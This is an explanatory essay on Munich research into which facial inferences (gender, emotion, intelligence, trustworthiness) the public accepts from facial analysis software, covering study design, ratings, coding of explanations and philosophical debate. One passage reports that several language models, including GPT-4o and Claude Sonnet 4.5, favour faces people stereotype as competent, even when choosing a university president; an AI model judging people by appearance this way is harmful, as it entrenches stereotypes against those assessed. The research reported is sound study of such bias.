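# Jens Grossklags and Severin Engelmann on what AI should infer from human faces

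## What were the researchers asking, and how did they put it to the public?

Facial analysis software uses an image of a person's face to assign them attributes, which range from gender and emotion to intelligence and trustworthiness. Since 2019, researchers at the Technical University of Munich have studied which of these attributes people think software may legitimately assign. Jens Grossklags heads the group, the Chair of Cyber Trust, and Severin Engelmann and Chiara Ullstein are lead authors on its studies of faces. On the university's page for *The Reasonable Inferences Project*, the group asks which inferences from faces the public considers reasonable.

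Companies already sell such inferences. *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI* (Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues, 2022) lists several products: Face++ estimates age, gender, emotion and beauty, FaceReader classifies six basic emotions, and Faception claims it can pick out people with a high IQ. The group's best-known study, *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces* (Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues, 2022), reports that millions of job applicants in the United States have gone through automated assessments that use their faces, among other things, to score their employability.

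Facial recognition, unlike facial analysis, establishes who someone is. The two can work in mostly the same way, which is perhaps why people confuse them. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) describe the difference in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*. A neural network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, called a face descriptor, that stays much the same across different pictures of one person. To recognise someone, a program compares the descriptor with those in a database to find a close match. To analyse someone, a program puts the same numbers into a formula that returns a score, for example on a scale from conservative to liberal. The Munich studies concern analysis only.

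### How a judgment gets into the software

To build the model, someone first picks a target variable, the attribute that the model will predict. Annotators, most of them crowd workers on online platforms, then label photographs with that attribute. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels, after which the model can score new faces. Training does not check whether the labels were true, or whether a photograph could show the attribute at all.

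A system from July 2026 illustrates these steps. In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot to form a first impression of a stranger. They chose Myers-Briggs types as the target variable. This popular scheme sorts people into 16 personalities by four either-or preferences, such as introvert or extravert. The labels came from votes on the types of 3,092 people in the Personality Database, which the team joined to 568,675 photographs. Because voters often disagreed, the team gave more weight to people with many votes and clear majorities, and ignored a person's label on any preference where the larger camp held 75 percent or less. That is sensible engineering, but it makes the model learn from cases where voters agree, and voters can agree and still be wrong about the person.

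The people who label images have little say in what the labels mean. Engelmann and colleagues cite field research at two data-processing companies, where the client's interests largely guided the annotators' work and the hierarchy gave them no way to voice ethical concerns. One review of nearly 500 prominent computer vision datasets found that 205 centred on faces, more than on any other object. Engelmann and colleagues argue that because a picture can be read in many ways, whoever reduces it to a few target variables owes an ethical justification for the choice.

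### Do faces reveal character?

Most psychological research on first impressions suggests that inferences from faces are inaccurate, which weakens one possible justification for making them. According to *Why is the literature on first impressions so focused on White faces?*, people form consistent impressions of a face after seeing it for less than a tenth of a second. These impressions "often have little or no basis in reality", yet they affect how people vote and how judges sentence. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study, reports a similar pattern more cautiously: observers agree strongly with one another, but their impressions correlate less well with more objective measures of the trait. However, *The Effectiveness of Multi-Label Classification and Multi-Output Regression in Social Trait Recognition* describes the research on accuracy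 as mixed, and Engelmann and colleagues acknowledge studies that find first impressions accurate, or at least not wholly invalid.

Critics see AI inference from faces as a return to the old error of physiognomy, the practice of reading character, intellect or moral worth from the face. The criminologist Cesare Lombroso, for instance, held that particular facial and bodily features distinguished different kinds of criminal, as *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) recounts. Some scholars have called for a ban on what they term "physiognomic AI".

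Other researchers report that faces do carry information about traits. To rule out the obvious explanations, Kosinski and colleagues photographed 591 people in black T-shirts at a private university, with hair pulled back, make-up and jewellery off and facial muscles relaxed. After they removed the influence of age, gender and ethnicity, an algorithm's predictions of political orientation correlated with people's own answers at 0.22, and human raters' predictions at 0.21, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, here about 5 percent. When the team applied the model to photographs of 3,401 politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.13, which accounts for under 2 percent of the variation. So there may well be a link, but one can infer very little from it about any one person. Kosinski and colleagues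 present the finding as a warning about privacy.

The most ambitious recent claim is that personality estimated from a photograph is linked to pay. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to estimate the "Big 5" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) of some 96,000 business school graduates from photographs, most from LinkedIn. Other researchers had trained the algorithm on photographs from people who had also filled in a personality questionnaire, and its estimates correlate with such self-reports at between 0.14 and 0.36. In their first job after graduation, men in the fifth with the most "desirable" estimated personalities earned 8.4 percent more than men in the bottom fifth. For women, the gap was 11.8 percent. After controls for race, attractiveness, school and features of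 the image, the gaps shrank to 4.3 percent for men and 4.7 percent for women.

Two things weaken this as evidence that faces reveal personality. The salaries are estimates that a data firm computes from employer, position, location and similar facts, so the study links predicted personality to predicted pay. And if recruiters favour certain faces, a photograph could predict pay without revealing anything about character. Guenzel and colleagues leave it to others to explain the link, and they acknowledge that the vast majority of the variation in careers remains unexplained. In the 2026 version of the paper, they add that people sort into occupations that value their estimated traits, and they repeat a warning about statistical discrimination and individual autonomy. Gizmodo called the work "AI phrenology", after the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

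Much of this dispute is about what a model predicts. The algorithm that Guenzel and colleagues used predicts how people describe themselves, while the system that Chen and colleagues built predicts how other people see them. The second system's top prediction among the 16 types matched the voters' label for 26 percent of the people in the test. Even a model that predicted such impressions perfectly would not measure anyone's character.

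In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (August 2026), Lehr, Lothe and Banaji showed four AI models pairs of computer-generated faces, altered so that people would find one more competent or trustworthy than the other. The faces didn't belong to real people, so there was no competence to detect. GPT-4o reliably picked the faces that people pick, even when asked whom to appoint as a university president. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern on competence and on such appointments, usually more strongly.

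### The 2019 paper on "reasonable" inferences

The Munich group came to the subject through data protection law. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" to protect people from conclusions that invade their privacy, damage their reputation or are hard to verify. In *Setting the Stage*, Engelmann and Grossklags (2019) asked what "reasonable" should mean when the evidence is a portrait. They considered a belief reasonable if it is in proportion to the evidence, and they set aside whether acting on it does harm.

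As a test case, the researchers uploaded two portraits to the public demonstration of Clarifai, an image-labelling service. It labelled a computer-generated portrait of a woman "woman" and "portrait", but also "pretty" and "intelligence". The labels for a man's face included "smile" and "crazy".

Engelmann and Grossklags sorted the labels by whether more evidence of the same kind could change the belief. "Smile" was wrong because the man was not smiling, but a smile is a reasonable thing to look for in a face. "Indoors" was a guess that another photograph of the scene could correct. "Intelligence" failed the test because more portraits of the same woman would make the claim neither more nor less likely, since the label rests on taking a physical feature as evidence of a mental one. "Pretty" also failed because it is a matter of taste, which no picture can refute.

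They called a label a first-order inference if someone could read it directly off the image, and a second-order inference if someone had to construct it by combining such observations. A second-order inference, such as "indoors", could still be reasonable in this scheme. The 2022 study uses these terms differently, for groups of inferences that people rated similarly.

The argument is tidy, but it depends on the premise that faces hold no evidence about minds, which Kosinski and Guenzel and their colleagues dispute. If their correlations hold up, a face is weak evidence. Even then, the 2019 standard would rule out an unqualified label such as "intelligent", because a confident belief would be far out of proportion to a correlation of 0.2.

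Engelmann and Grossklags ended by suggesting that human practice may be a poor benchmark for machines. AI researchers often defend facial inferences by pointing out that people make them all the time, but people make systematic errors in reasoning, such as judging mental ability by physical appearance. They also raised the possibility that an inference becomes reasonable only when the person it describes agrees with it.

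### Why ask non-experts?

Within months the group asked the public about this, meaning people without special training in AI, though it published the results only in 2022. The doubt raised in 2019 about how well people read faces was no reason not to consult them, because someone who is bad at spotting an honest face may still have a considered view on whether an employer's software should try.

Engelmann and colleagues give several reasons for wanting the public's view. Experts usually draw up principles instead, such as transparency, justice and responsibility, but these are so abstract that a company can profess them and change nothing, a practice known as ethics washing. Such principles also miss context, which matters because an inference that seems harmless in one setting may be objectionable in another. Finally, the researchers argue on democratic grounds that where those who commission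 datasets face little pressure to justify their labels, the people in the pictures should have at least some voice in how software interprets them.

Engelmann and colleagues call this approach "at least complementary" to conceptual ethics. That claim seems suitably modest, because a majority can approve of an inference that has no scientific basis.

### The design of the 2022 study

The researchers ran a vignette study, in which participants read and judge a short invented scenario whose details vary at random. Three details varied, with two, six and two versions, which made 24 groups. Each participant was in only one group.

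Engelmann and colleagues wrote two versions of the scenario to learn whether people judge the same inference differently when more depends on it. In the advertising version, a company used AI to draw conclusions about social media users from their portrait images and show them more suitable product advertisements. The researchers specified products because political advertising might have raised the stakes. In the hiring version, a company did the same with application photos and used the results, together with other assessments, to decide whether a candidate suited the job. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the stakes, because advertising and hiring also differ in what information is relevant and what the law forbids, and either difference could affect people's answers.

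The researchers also varied one word between participants, who each said whether they agreed that an inference was either reasonable, fair, justifiable, acceptable, responsible or appropriate. If everyone had judged fairness, the results might have reflected that word's associations. "Reasonable" has a similar problem, since some people take it to mean logical and others take it to mean decent.

The third detail was whether participants saw a dictionary definition of the word. Half of them did, and the rest relied on their own understanding. The appendix to Engelmann and colleagues' study defines something as fair, for instance, if it is "based on equality without favoritism or discrimination". Both variations tested how firm people's views were. If a synonym or a definition could shift the answers, there would be little point in reporting them as the public's opinion.

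Every participant then judged the same eight inferences. Engelmann and colleagues chose inferences that made at least some sense in both contexts, and limited the number to eight to keep the task manageable.

- Gender and skin color are common attributes in facial analysis, and emotion expression is the business of a whole industry.
- Intelligent, trustworthy, assertive and likable come from the psychology of first impressions.
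- Wearing glasses stands for facial accessories, because glasses vary less in form than piercings or tattoos.

For each inference, participants gave a rating from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), with 4 as neutral, or ticked "can't answer". They then explained the rating in writing. The explanations showed the researchers the reasoning behind the ratings and helped them spot careless answers. But because the rating came first, some explanations may be after-the-fact justifications for a gut reaction.

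The researchers deliberately showed participants no faces. A sample portrait would have set off the impressions the researchers were asking about, and a person who found the face trustworthy might have been less critical of software that rated it the same way. The answers therefore concern facial inferences in principle. They don't show how people would react to an inference about their own photograph, or to a product whose maker advertises high accuracy and lower costs. Engelmann and colleagues leave such trade-offs to future studies, along with the analysis of video.

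The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. It offered a large pool, and its workers have labelled some of the most important datasets in computer vision, so the researchers were partly asking the kind of people whose judgments end up in the software. Only workers with an approval rating above 95 percent could take part. The researchers used a trial run with 120 workers to estimate how long the task would take, then set a payment above the US minimum wage.

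The researchers kept 3,745 of the 4,752 responses after their checks. They removed 418 people who had answered at least twice as fast as the typical participant and 453 who failed an attention check. The other 136 people removed were mostly very quick respondents and people who had given all eight inferences the same rating. Someone who rejects every facial inference on principle would also give eight identical ratings, so it matters that the researchers inspected these cases by hand and removed them only when two researchers agreed. The final sample had 1,869 people in the advertising context and 1,876 in the hiring context.

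Ullstein and colleagues, who reused part of these data in a 2022 paper, report that the participants were workers registered in the United States and that the data were collected at the end of 2019 and the beginning of 2020. They give the final sample as 3,102, which is 643 fewer. Stricter exclusions might explain the gap, but the step-by-step record in the appendix supports the larger figure. The participants were paid online workers from a single country, and the sample is not presented as representative of its population. They also answered before chatbots had made AI part of daily life, and Engelmann and colleagues expect norms about such inferences to shift over time.

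## Which inferences did people accept, and for what reasons?

On average, people accepted software that infers gender, skin color, emotion expression or glasses from a face to choose advertisements, but they had more doubts about using these inferences to choose employees. They rejected inferences about intelligence, trustworthiness, assertiveness and likability in both cases. The table gives the mean ratings from Engelmann and colleagues, where 4 is neutral and a higher number means more rejection.

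| Inference | Advertising | Hiring | Difference | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses | 2.03 | 3.16 | +1.13 | 0.59 |
| Gender | 2.66 | 3.82 | +1.16 | 0.62 |
| Skin color | 2.88 | 4.19 | +1.31 | 0.61 |
| Emotion expression | 2.97 | 3.62 | +0.65 | 0.36 |
| Assertive | 4.69 | 4.89 | +0.20 | 0.11 |
| Likable | 5.04 | 5.16 | +0.12 | 0.06 |
| Intelligent | 5.25 | 5.34 | +0.09 | 0.05 |
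| Trustworthy | 5.29 | 5.18 | −0.11 | 0.06 |

The effect size in the last column is the difference between the two means divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The mean rating for skin color is 2.88 in advertising and 4.19 in hiring. Individual ratings typically lie about two points from the mean, so this 1.31-point difference gives an effect size of about 0.6. The means for likable differ by only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance. Of the four character traits, only assertive shows a statistically significant difference, which the researchers call negligible.

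Glasses are a surprise. Hardly anyone would call it sensitive information, yet the rating shifts almost as far as the one for gender.

### Did people reject gender and emotion in hiring?

In their introduction, Engelmann and colleagues write that a majority found inferences of gender, skin color and emotion expression permissible in advertising but impermissible in hiring. The mean ratings don't support the claim about hiring, where only skin color fell on the disagreeing side of neutral. Gender (3.82) and emotion expression (3.62) were on the agreeing side.

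In the hiring context, fewer than half of responses disagreed with inferring gender, emotion expression or skin color, which is consistent with the means. The shares were roughly 39 percent for gender, about a third for emotion expression and just under half for skin color, calculated from the percentages and totals that the researchers published with the written reasons.

The abstract more carefully reports that people agreed with inferences such as skin color and gender in advertising "but not the hiring decision context". A mean just below 4 can fairly count as not agreeing. It might be better to say that people mostly accepted these inferences in advertising and were divided about them in hiring. Skin color was especially divisive, with the most spread-out ratings of the eight inferences. Its mean of 4.19 probably reflects people at both ends of the scale more than general indifference.

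### Two groups of inferences

The researchers used exploratory factor analysis to find out whether the eight ratings reflected a smaller number of underlying attitudes. For example, if people who object to inferring trustworthiness also tend to object to inferring intelligence, one attitude may lie behind both ratings. Researchers then look for the smallest set of such attitudes, called factors, that reproduces the correlations between the ratings reasonably well. Each inference has a loading on each factor, which is close to 1 if the rating follows that factor closely and close to 0 if it does not.

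Two factors were enough to describe people's views on the inferences. Intelligent, trustworthy, assertive and likable loaded on one factor at 0.78 to 0.86, and Engelmann and colleagues called these second-order inferences. Gender, skin color, emotion expression and wearing glasses loaded on the other at 0.53 to 0.78, and they called these first-order inferences. The two factors were practically uncorrelated, so someone's view on inferring gender barely predicts their view on inferring trustworthiness. The researchers randomly split the data in half three times and found the same two groups in every half.

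The names describe how ratings cluster, and the researchers say they did not mean them mainly as an interpretation of what people think. That caution matters most for emotion expression, which has the weakest loading in its group and split off on its own when the researchers tried three factors instead of two.

They then used the two groups to test what else affected the ratings. After allowing for the other variables, context accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in first-order ratings and had no significant effect on second-order ratings. Age slightly affected first-order ratings, and knowledge of AI slightly affected both. Gender, occupation and education did not affect either.

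The choice of word ("fair", "reasonable" and so on) had no significant effect in these follow-up analyses. Wording did have a significant effect in a multivariate test of both groups of ratings together, but it explained only about 0.5 percent of the variation. That result is in the appendix but missing from the main text's list of effects. Showing people a definition had no detectable effect in any of the tests. So the claim that people's judgments were robust is correct for practical purposes, at least for changes of vocabulary.

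### How the researchers sorted 29,760 explanations

No earlier study had a scheme for classifying such explanations, so the researchers built one from the explanations themselves. One researcher read 500 of them and noted recurring kinds of reasoning, a second did the same for 250 of these, and together they settled on a set of labels. Two researchers then independently labelled 1,250 randomly chosen explanations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.953, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

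The final scheme had seven codes:

- AI can tell
- AI cannot tell
- The inference is relevant for the decision
- The inference is not relevant for the decision
- The inference creates harm, such as discrimination
- AI has human biases
- Incomprehensible responses

The first two codes cover evidentialist justifications, which concern whether a face gives enough evidence for the inference. The next three cover pragmatist justifications, which concern whether making the inference is useful, irrelevant or harmful. Complaints about bias can be evidentialist, as when one participant worried that software might inherit its creator's bias and so get trustworthiness wrong, or pragmatist, as when another worried that it might favour one sex.

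To label the remaining comments, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model that can learn to sort short texts into categories, on 1,001 labelled comments. In a test on 250 other labelled comments, it chose the right label 95 percent of the time. Accuracy on the full set may be somewhat lower, because the researchers had gathered some labelled comments specifically as examples of each code. The model also processed at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each comment, so it probably missed the end of longer explanations.

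### What people wrote

Far more people rejected second-order inferences than accepted them, and those who rejected them mostly gave the same reason in both contexts. As one put it, "You can not tell if a person is likable or not in a photo." Reasons for rejecting first-order inferences varied more and depended on the context. The table shows the share of each reason among people who disagreed with an inference. The columns do not add up to 100 percent because some people gave a reason that did not fit their rating.

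| Reason for rejecting | Second-order, advertising | Second-order, hiring | First-order, advertising | First-order, hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot tell | 72.1% | 75.4% | 25.0% | 15.4% |
| Not relevant | 10.1% | 7.2% | 26.4% | 50.7% |
| Creates harm | 6.5% | 5.6% | 25.7% | 21.1% |
| AI has human biases | 5.0% | 3.8% | 11.4% | 3.9% |

In hiring, about half of those who rejected a first-order inference called it irrelevant. One participant wrote, "Color should not matter in job hiring," and added that it would be discrimination. The researchers coded this comment as harm, though it is also close to a claim of irrelevance. Of those who rejected inferring skin color in hiring, 36 percent mentioned harm, compared with 24 percent for gender. A few people would have let an employer infer skin color to make its workforce more diverse.

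Most people who accepted first-order inferences, 63 percent in advertising and 68 percent in hiring, said that AI can tell such things from a face. Others said the inference was relevant. In advertising, 29 percent of those who accepted inferring gender gave this reason, including one who thought that men might not want to see ads for bras. Some people who accepted inferring gender still noted that a binary label leaves people out, and some who accepted inferring skin color warned that lighting distorts it and that it doesn't establish race.

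People disagreed about whether AI can infer emotion expression from a face. About two thirds of those who accepted the inference said that AI can tell, many of them assuming that a face shows what someone feels. Among those who rejected it, more than a third in each context said that AI cannot tell, for instance because a person can look joyful and feel something else. Some emotion researchers also dispute the older view that facial expressions reliably indicate emotions, arguing that the same expression can mean different things in different situations.

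Engelmann and colleagues were most troubled by the answers of people who accepted second-order inferences in hiring. Only 22 percent of them said that AI can tell whether someone has the trait, while 54.8 percent said that the trait was relevant. One participant, who wanted the AI to assess likability as best it could, wrote, "You have to be likable to be successful on these teams." That is a good reason for an employer to care about likability, but not to think that a photograph shows it. Engelmann and colleagues stress that the vast majority of participants did not reason this way.

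### Should the context change the verdict?

Engelmann and colleagues think that it should not. Their argument is short, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an inference from a face is acceptable depends only on whether the face gives enough evidence for it.
2. Using the inference for hiring instead of advertising does not change that evidence.
3. So the change of use should not change whether the inference is acceptable.

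They conclude that considerations of relevance can make an invalid inference look legitimate. In his dissertation, *Understanding the Legitimacy of Digital Socio-Technical Classification Systems* (2023), Engelmann calls this a "legitimization pitfall," in which someone without evidence for an inference can point to its beneficial consequences instead.

The second premise is close to true. People may pose differently for an application photo than for social media, but that hardly affects what a face reveals about intelligence. The conclusion depends mostly on the first premise, and Engelmann and colleagues don't really argue for it. They ask why anything other than evidence should count.

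They seem to want the argument to apply only to people who accept a weak inference because it is useful, but it applies equally to people who reject a well-supported one because it is irrelevant or discriminatory. Software can often detect skin color in a good photograph. If only evidence counted, someone who accepted that inference for choosing advertisements would have no grounds to object to it in hiring. About 84 percent of those who rejected the skin color inference in hiring gave irrelevance or harm as their reason, and it is hard to believe they were all mistaken.

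The study did not separate drawing an inference from using it. When participants judged "this sort of inference", they knew what the company would do with the results. Someone who rated skin color at 7 in hiring may have objected only to an employer acting on the inference, not to the inference itself.

Philosophers draw the same distinction in debates about profiling. An essay from Philosophie.ch (2022) discusses a woman at a club who assumes a Black man is a member of staff, because most of the staff are Black, and asks him to fetch her coat. According to what the essay calls the "Action view", her evidence supports her belief, and she does wrong only by acting on it. If participants reasoned this way, their answers do not conflict with the first premise. The researchers could have tested this by asking about software that draws an inference and then deletes it.

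That question might not have settled everything, because some philosophers hold that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, consider whether this extends to AI predictions. Their example is COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gave a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours an 8, and a white man with two armed robberies and an attempted one a 3. One of the two authors finds it intuitive that the score itself wronged her, but the other doesn't share that intuition for a case where nobody had acted on the score or made it known.

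### Can higher stakes demand more evidence?

Another reply accepts that evidence is what matters but holds that the amount needed can vary. Basu (2023), in *The Ethics of Belief*, gives the example of two people who want to deposit their pay cheques on a Friday and see a long queue at the bank. One is fairly sure that the bank also opens on Saturday. If nothing depends on when they deposit the cheques, that seems a good enough reason to come back the next day. If they will miss a mortgage payment unless the money arrives by Monday, it no longer seems enough, although their evidence is the same.

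Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment. Moral encroachment, which Basu defends, holds that the risk of wronging someone can raise the threshold in the same way. Quanbeck and Worsnip's *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* summarizes the general idea as the claim that a belief needs stronger evidence when relying on it risks significant practical or moral harm. If that is right, the conclusion about context does not follow, because the amount of evidence required can go up while the evidence stays the same.

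Opponents, whom Ma and Valton call "purists", reply that only considerations related to truth affect what one ought to believe. The argument from Engelmann and colleagues depends on something like purism, although Engelmann asks at the end of his dissertation whether the seriousness of the consequences could justify a less strict standard of evidence.

The ratings fit moral encroachment rather well. A face gives too little evidence of trustworthiness to meet even a low standard, so people reject that inference in every context. It gives fairly good evidence of gender, which might be enough to choose an advertisement but not to decide whom to hire. There is also some evidence that people reason this way in general. In three studies in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning* (2021), Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people demand more evidence for morally risky beliefs than for morally beneficial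 ones.

But the written reasons fit that explanation less well. If people applied a higher standard of evidence in hiring, many more of them should have complained that AI cannot tell. The published percentages and totals imply that, for the four first-order inferences, such complaints rose from about 260 in advertising to about 400 in hiring, while complaints of irrelevance rose from about 280 to about 1,330. So a stricter standard of evidence may account for a little of the shift, but most of those who objected were saying that an employer should not use the information.

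Moral encroachment doesn't support the people who accepted inferring likability in hiring because employers need it, either. On that view, the inference would need better evidence in hiring than in advertising because more is at stake for an applicant than for someone looking at an advertisement, yet the photograph provides no more evidence. The criticism from Engelmann and colleagues therefore survives both replies in this case, but the broader claim that context should make no difference does not.

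### Kinds of people or kinds of reasons?

Engelmann and colleagues write in their abstract that non-experts "are either 'evidentialists' or 'pragmatists'", but their method does not establish that each participant was only one of these. They labelled explanations, and each participant wrote up to eight. The same group of people mostly cited missing evidence when they rejected inferences about trustworthiness in hiring and irrelevance when they rejected inferences about gender, which suggests that many switched between the two kinds of reason.

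Some people addressed both whether a trait was relevant and whether a photo could show it in one sentence. In the follow-up study by Ullstein and colleagues, which allowed several codes per explanation, one participant wrote "You want to hire smart people" and then doubted that a photo could show who is smart. The 2022 scheme gave each comment a single label, so a remark like this could count only as a comment about relevance or as one about what a photo can show.

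The labels may also separate moral and factual objections more neatly than people do. In an experiment Basu describes, participants were told of someone who had guessed that a surgeon was more likely to be a man. They judged this person not only unfair but also inaccurate, although the guess was statistically correct. Some of those who wrote that AI cannot tell may likewise have found the inference offensive before they judged it unreliable.

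"Evidentialist" is a strong word for these participants. *The Ethics of Belief*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses it for the position that people should form beliefs "always and only on the basis of sufficient evidence". Someone who writes that a photo can't show intelligence is making a much narrower claim, and might appeal to usefulness in the next answer. It is safer to read the two terms as describing kinds of reasons. The researchers don't report how many participants gave the same kind of reason for all eight inferences, which they would need to do to show that the terms also describe kinds of people.

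## Do the findings hold for people trained in AI and in other countries?

The participants in the 2022 survey were online workers in the United States, and most had no special training in AI. People who know how the software works might judge it differently, though earlier research doesn't make clear whether they would judge it more or less favorably. Ullstein and colleagues cite one study in which people with more technical knowledge thought AI decisions were fairer, and another in which people with more programming knowledge thought an algorithm's division of household chores was less fair.

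### People trained in AI

To find out, Ullstein and colleagues compared how three groups judged the same eight inferences in the advertising and hiring contexts:

- The AI-competent group consisted of 122 people, recruited mainly among graduate and doctoral students of AI at two European universities and a research institute. The researchers used a nine-question test of AI knowledge to select them.
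- The non-experts were 122 people drawn at random from participants in the earlier survey who had described their own knowledge of AI as slight.
- As a check, the researchers added 102 undergraduates at a European university, who resembled the AI-competent group in age, gender and country but did not have its training.

The table gives each group's mean rating across all eight inferences.

| Group | Advertising | Hiring |
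|---|---|---|
| AI-competent | 3.90 | 4.54 |
| Non-experts | 3.88 | 4.54 |
| Undergraduates | 4.06 | 4.71 |

All three groups were significantly more critical in hiring than in advertising. AI-competent participants and non-experts did not differ significantly on any inference. The paper's title describes both groups as tending to oppose facial analysis. That is true of hiring, but in advertising both groups' averages were slightly on the agreeing side of neutral. These averages also depend on which inferences were included, and half of them were character traits.

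### Could the groups still disagree?

The two groups could still differ, because a comparison this small can miss a real difference. Judging by the number of written answers, the advertising scenario had about 66 AI-competent people and 61 non-experts. If ratings varied as much as in the 2022 survey, the groups' average ratings of an inference would have to differ by about a full point to be statistically significant after the usual correction for running several tests. In that survey, the average rating for gender differed between advertising and hiring by only slightly more than that. If trained people were half a point stricter about an inference such as emotion expression, this study would probably not have detected it.

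The averages across all eight inferences are better evidence because much of the noise cancels out. They differ by 0.02 points in advertising and not at all in hiring, with a margin of error, by a rough calculation, of about 0.35 points either way. A large overall disagreement is therefore unlikely, but trained people might still be stricter about some inferences and more lenient about others. To establish agreement, the researchers would have had to decide what size of difference is too small to matter, and then show that their data rule out anything bigger.

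In the 2022 survey, which was large enough to detect small effects, Engelmann and colleagues found that knowledge of AI accounted for about 1.2 percent of the variation in first-order ratings and 2.2 percent in second-order ratings, after allowing for other variables. They don't report whether people who knew more were stricter or more lenient. So it would be safer to say that any effect of AI competence on ratings is probably small than to conclude, as Ullstein and colleagues do, that there was none.

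### Different reasons for similar ratings

The researchers also coded all 2,768 written explanations by hand. People with AI training raised ethical concerns more often than either of the other groups, though only a minority did. Both groups without training wrote more about whether an inference was relevant.

Ullstein and colleagues also report that non-experts called a photo insufficient evidence more often than AI-competent participants did. For character traits in hiring, the share was 56.7 percent among the non-experts from the earlier survey and 37.5 percent among the AI-competent. But it was only 39.3 percent among the undergraduates, who had no special training either. The difference may therefore have more to do with age, country or recruitment method than with AI training.

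Some trained participants attributed the problem to the training data. One wrote that labels for trustworthiness reflect "societal stereotypes and not actual trustworthyness". Another made a similar observation but used it to defend inferring likability. Some people's looks appeal to more people than others' do, the participant argued, so software could learn who is likable on average. That argument supports predicting impressions, as the personality model from Chen and colleagues does. Chen and colleagues warn that the model's outputs should play no part in high-stakes decisions. Ullstein and colleagues go further and worry that even software that predicts only "perceived trustworthiness" helps perpetuate stereotypes.

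One participant distinguished between drawing an inference and using it, a distinction the ratings could not capture. This person wrote that detecting skin color should be trivial for software, so it was reasonable to expect the inference, but "It is NOT reasonable that this information should be used" to judge whether someone suits a job. At least some of the objections in hiring are therefore to how the employer uses the result.

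Nearly all the AI-competent participants were under 35. The researchers also acknowledge that they surveyed nobody from industry, so the study can't show what the people who build and sell these products think.

### Four countries

Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2024) surveyed 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States between December 2022 and March 2023 for *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI*. Participants read about a fictitious company, ImageInsight, whose software analysed portraits either to choose product advertisements or to decide which job applicants to interview. The researchers replaced "assertive" and "likable" with "age" and "beautiful" among the eight inferences.

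An online survey company recruited participants to match each country's population by gender and age, which improved on the earlier sample. But the participants were still people who join online panels, and about two thirds of those in Kenya had a university degree, although the researchers had aimed for half.

The researchers give mean ratings for six inferences, combined across the four countries:

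| Inference | Advertising | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Skin color | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Emotion expression | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Beautiful | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Trustworthy | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Intelligent | 5.1 | 4.9 |

The results are much like those of 2022. People in all four countries tended to reject inferring trustworthiness and intelligence, mostly on the grounds that a portrait or an AI system can't reveal them. The opposition was moderate, since 5 on the scale means "rather disagree". Individual ratings typically lay almost two points from the mean, so quite a few people must have accepted these inferences. Higher stakes didn't make people stricter about them, as both means are slightly lower in hiring.

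Ratings for skin color varied most, within and between countries. Many people thought that software could easily detect it, while others called it irrelevant or discriminatory. People also disagreed about "beautiful". Those who objected usually said that beauty is subjective, and one participant expected the result to reflect only "the programmers view of beauty".

### How the team classified 35,579 answers

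The researchers wanted categories that would fit answers from all four countries, so they formed four teams of two, each familiar with the language, and usually the country, of the answers it read. Over six months and four workshops, the teams started from the codes of the earlier studies, tried them on samples, and revised them until everyone agreed. They ended up with twelve codes: four favourable to an inference, six unfavourable and two neutral.

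The new scheme splits the 2022 scheme's "AI cannot tell" category into the objection that a portrait doesn't contain the information and the objection that AI isn't capable of the task. Someone who holds only the second objection might change their mind as the software improves.

The teams then labelled several thousand answers by hand and used them to train three language models, one each for English, Spanish and Japanese. To keep one team's labelling habits from shaping its own country's results, the researchers translated the answers so they could train each model on data from all four countries. Direct machine translation between Spanish and Japanese produced errors in almost 30 percent of the cases they checked, and translating through English reduced this to 14 percent. The researchers then ran all three models on every answer and assigned a code if any model gave it a probability of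 at least 50 percent.

The first version left 6,677 answers without a code. After the researchers labelled some of these and retrained the models, only 1,226 answers remained uncoded, but the F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0.71. F1 combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the program finds, so a program with 71 percent on both would score 0.71. The 2022 classifier scored above 0.94 on each of its codes, but its task was easier because it involved only seven codes, one language and one code per answer.

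An F1 score of 0.71 is too low to trust the code on any particular answer, but overall shares can be more accurate because missed codes and false ones partly cancel out. Differences of a few percentage points between countries mean little. Larger ones are more credible, since errors that affect every country equally tend to shrink a gap rather than create one. But the model could create a gap if it makes different mistakes in different languages, and the researchers don't report accuracy by country.

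### Where people were most favourable

The table shows the share of favourable, unfavourable and neutral reasons in each country.

| Country | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 53.1% | 42.9% | 4.0% |
| USA | 42.1% | 51.1% | 6.7% |
| Argentina | 38.0% | 55.3% | 6.7% |
| Japan | 30.8% | 58.4% | 10.8% |

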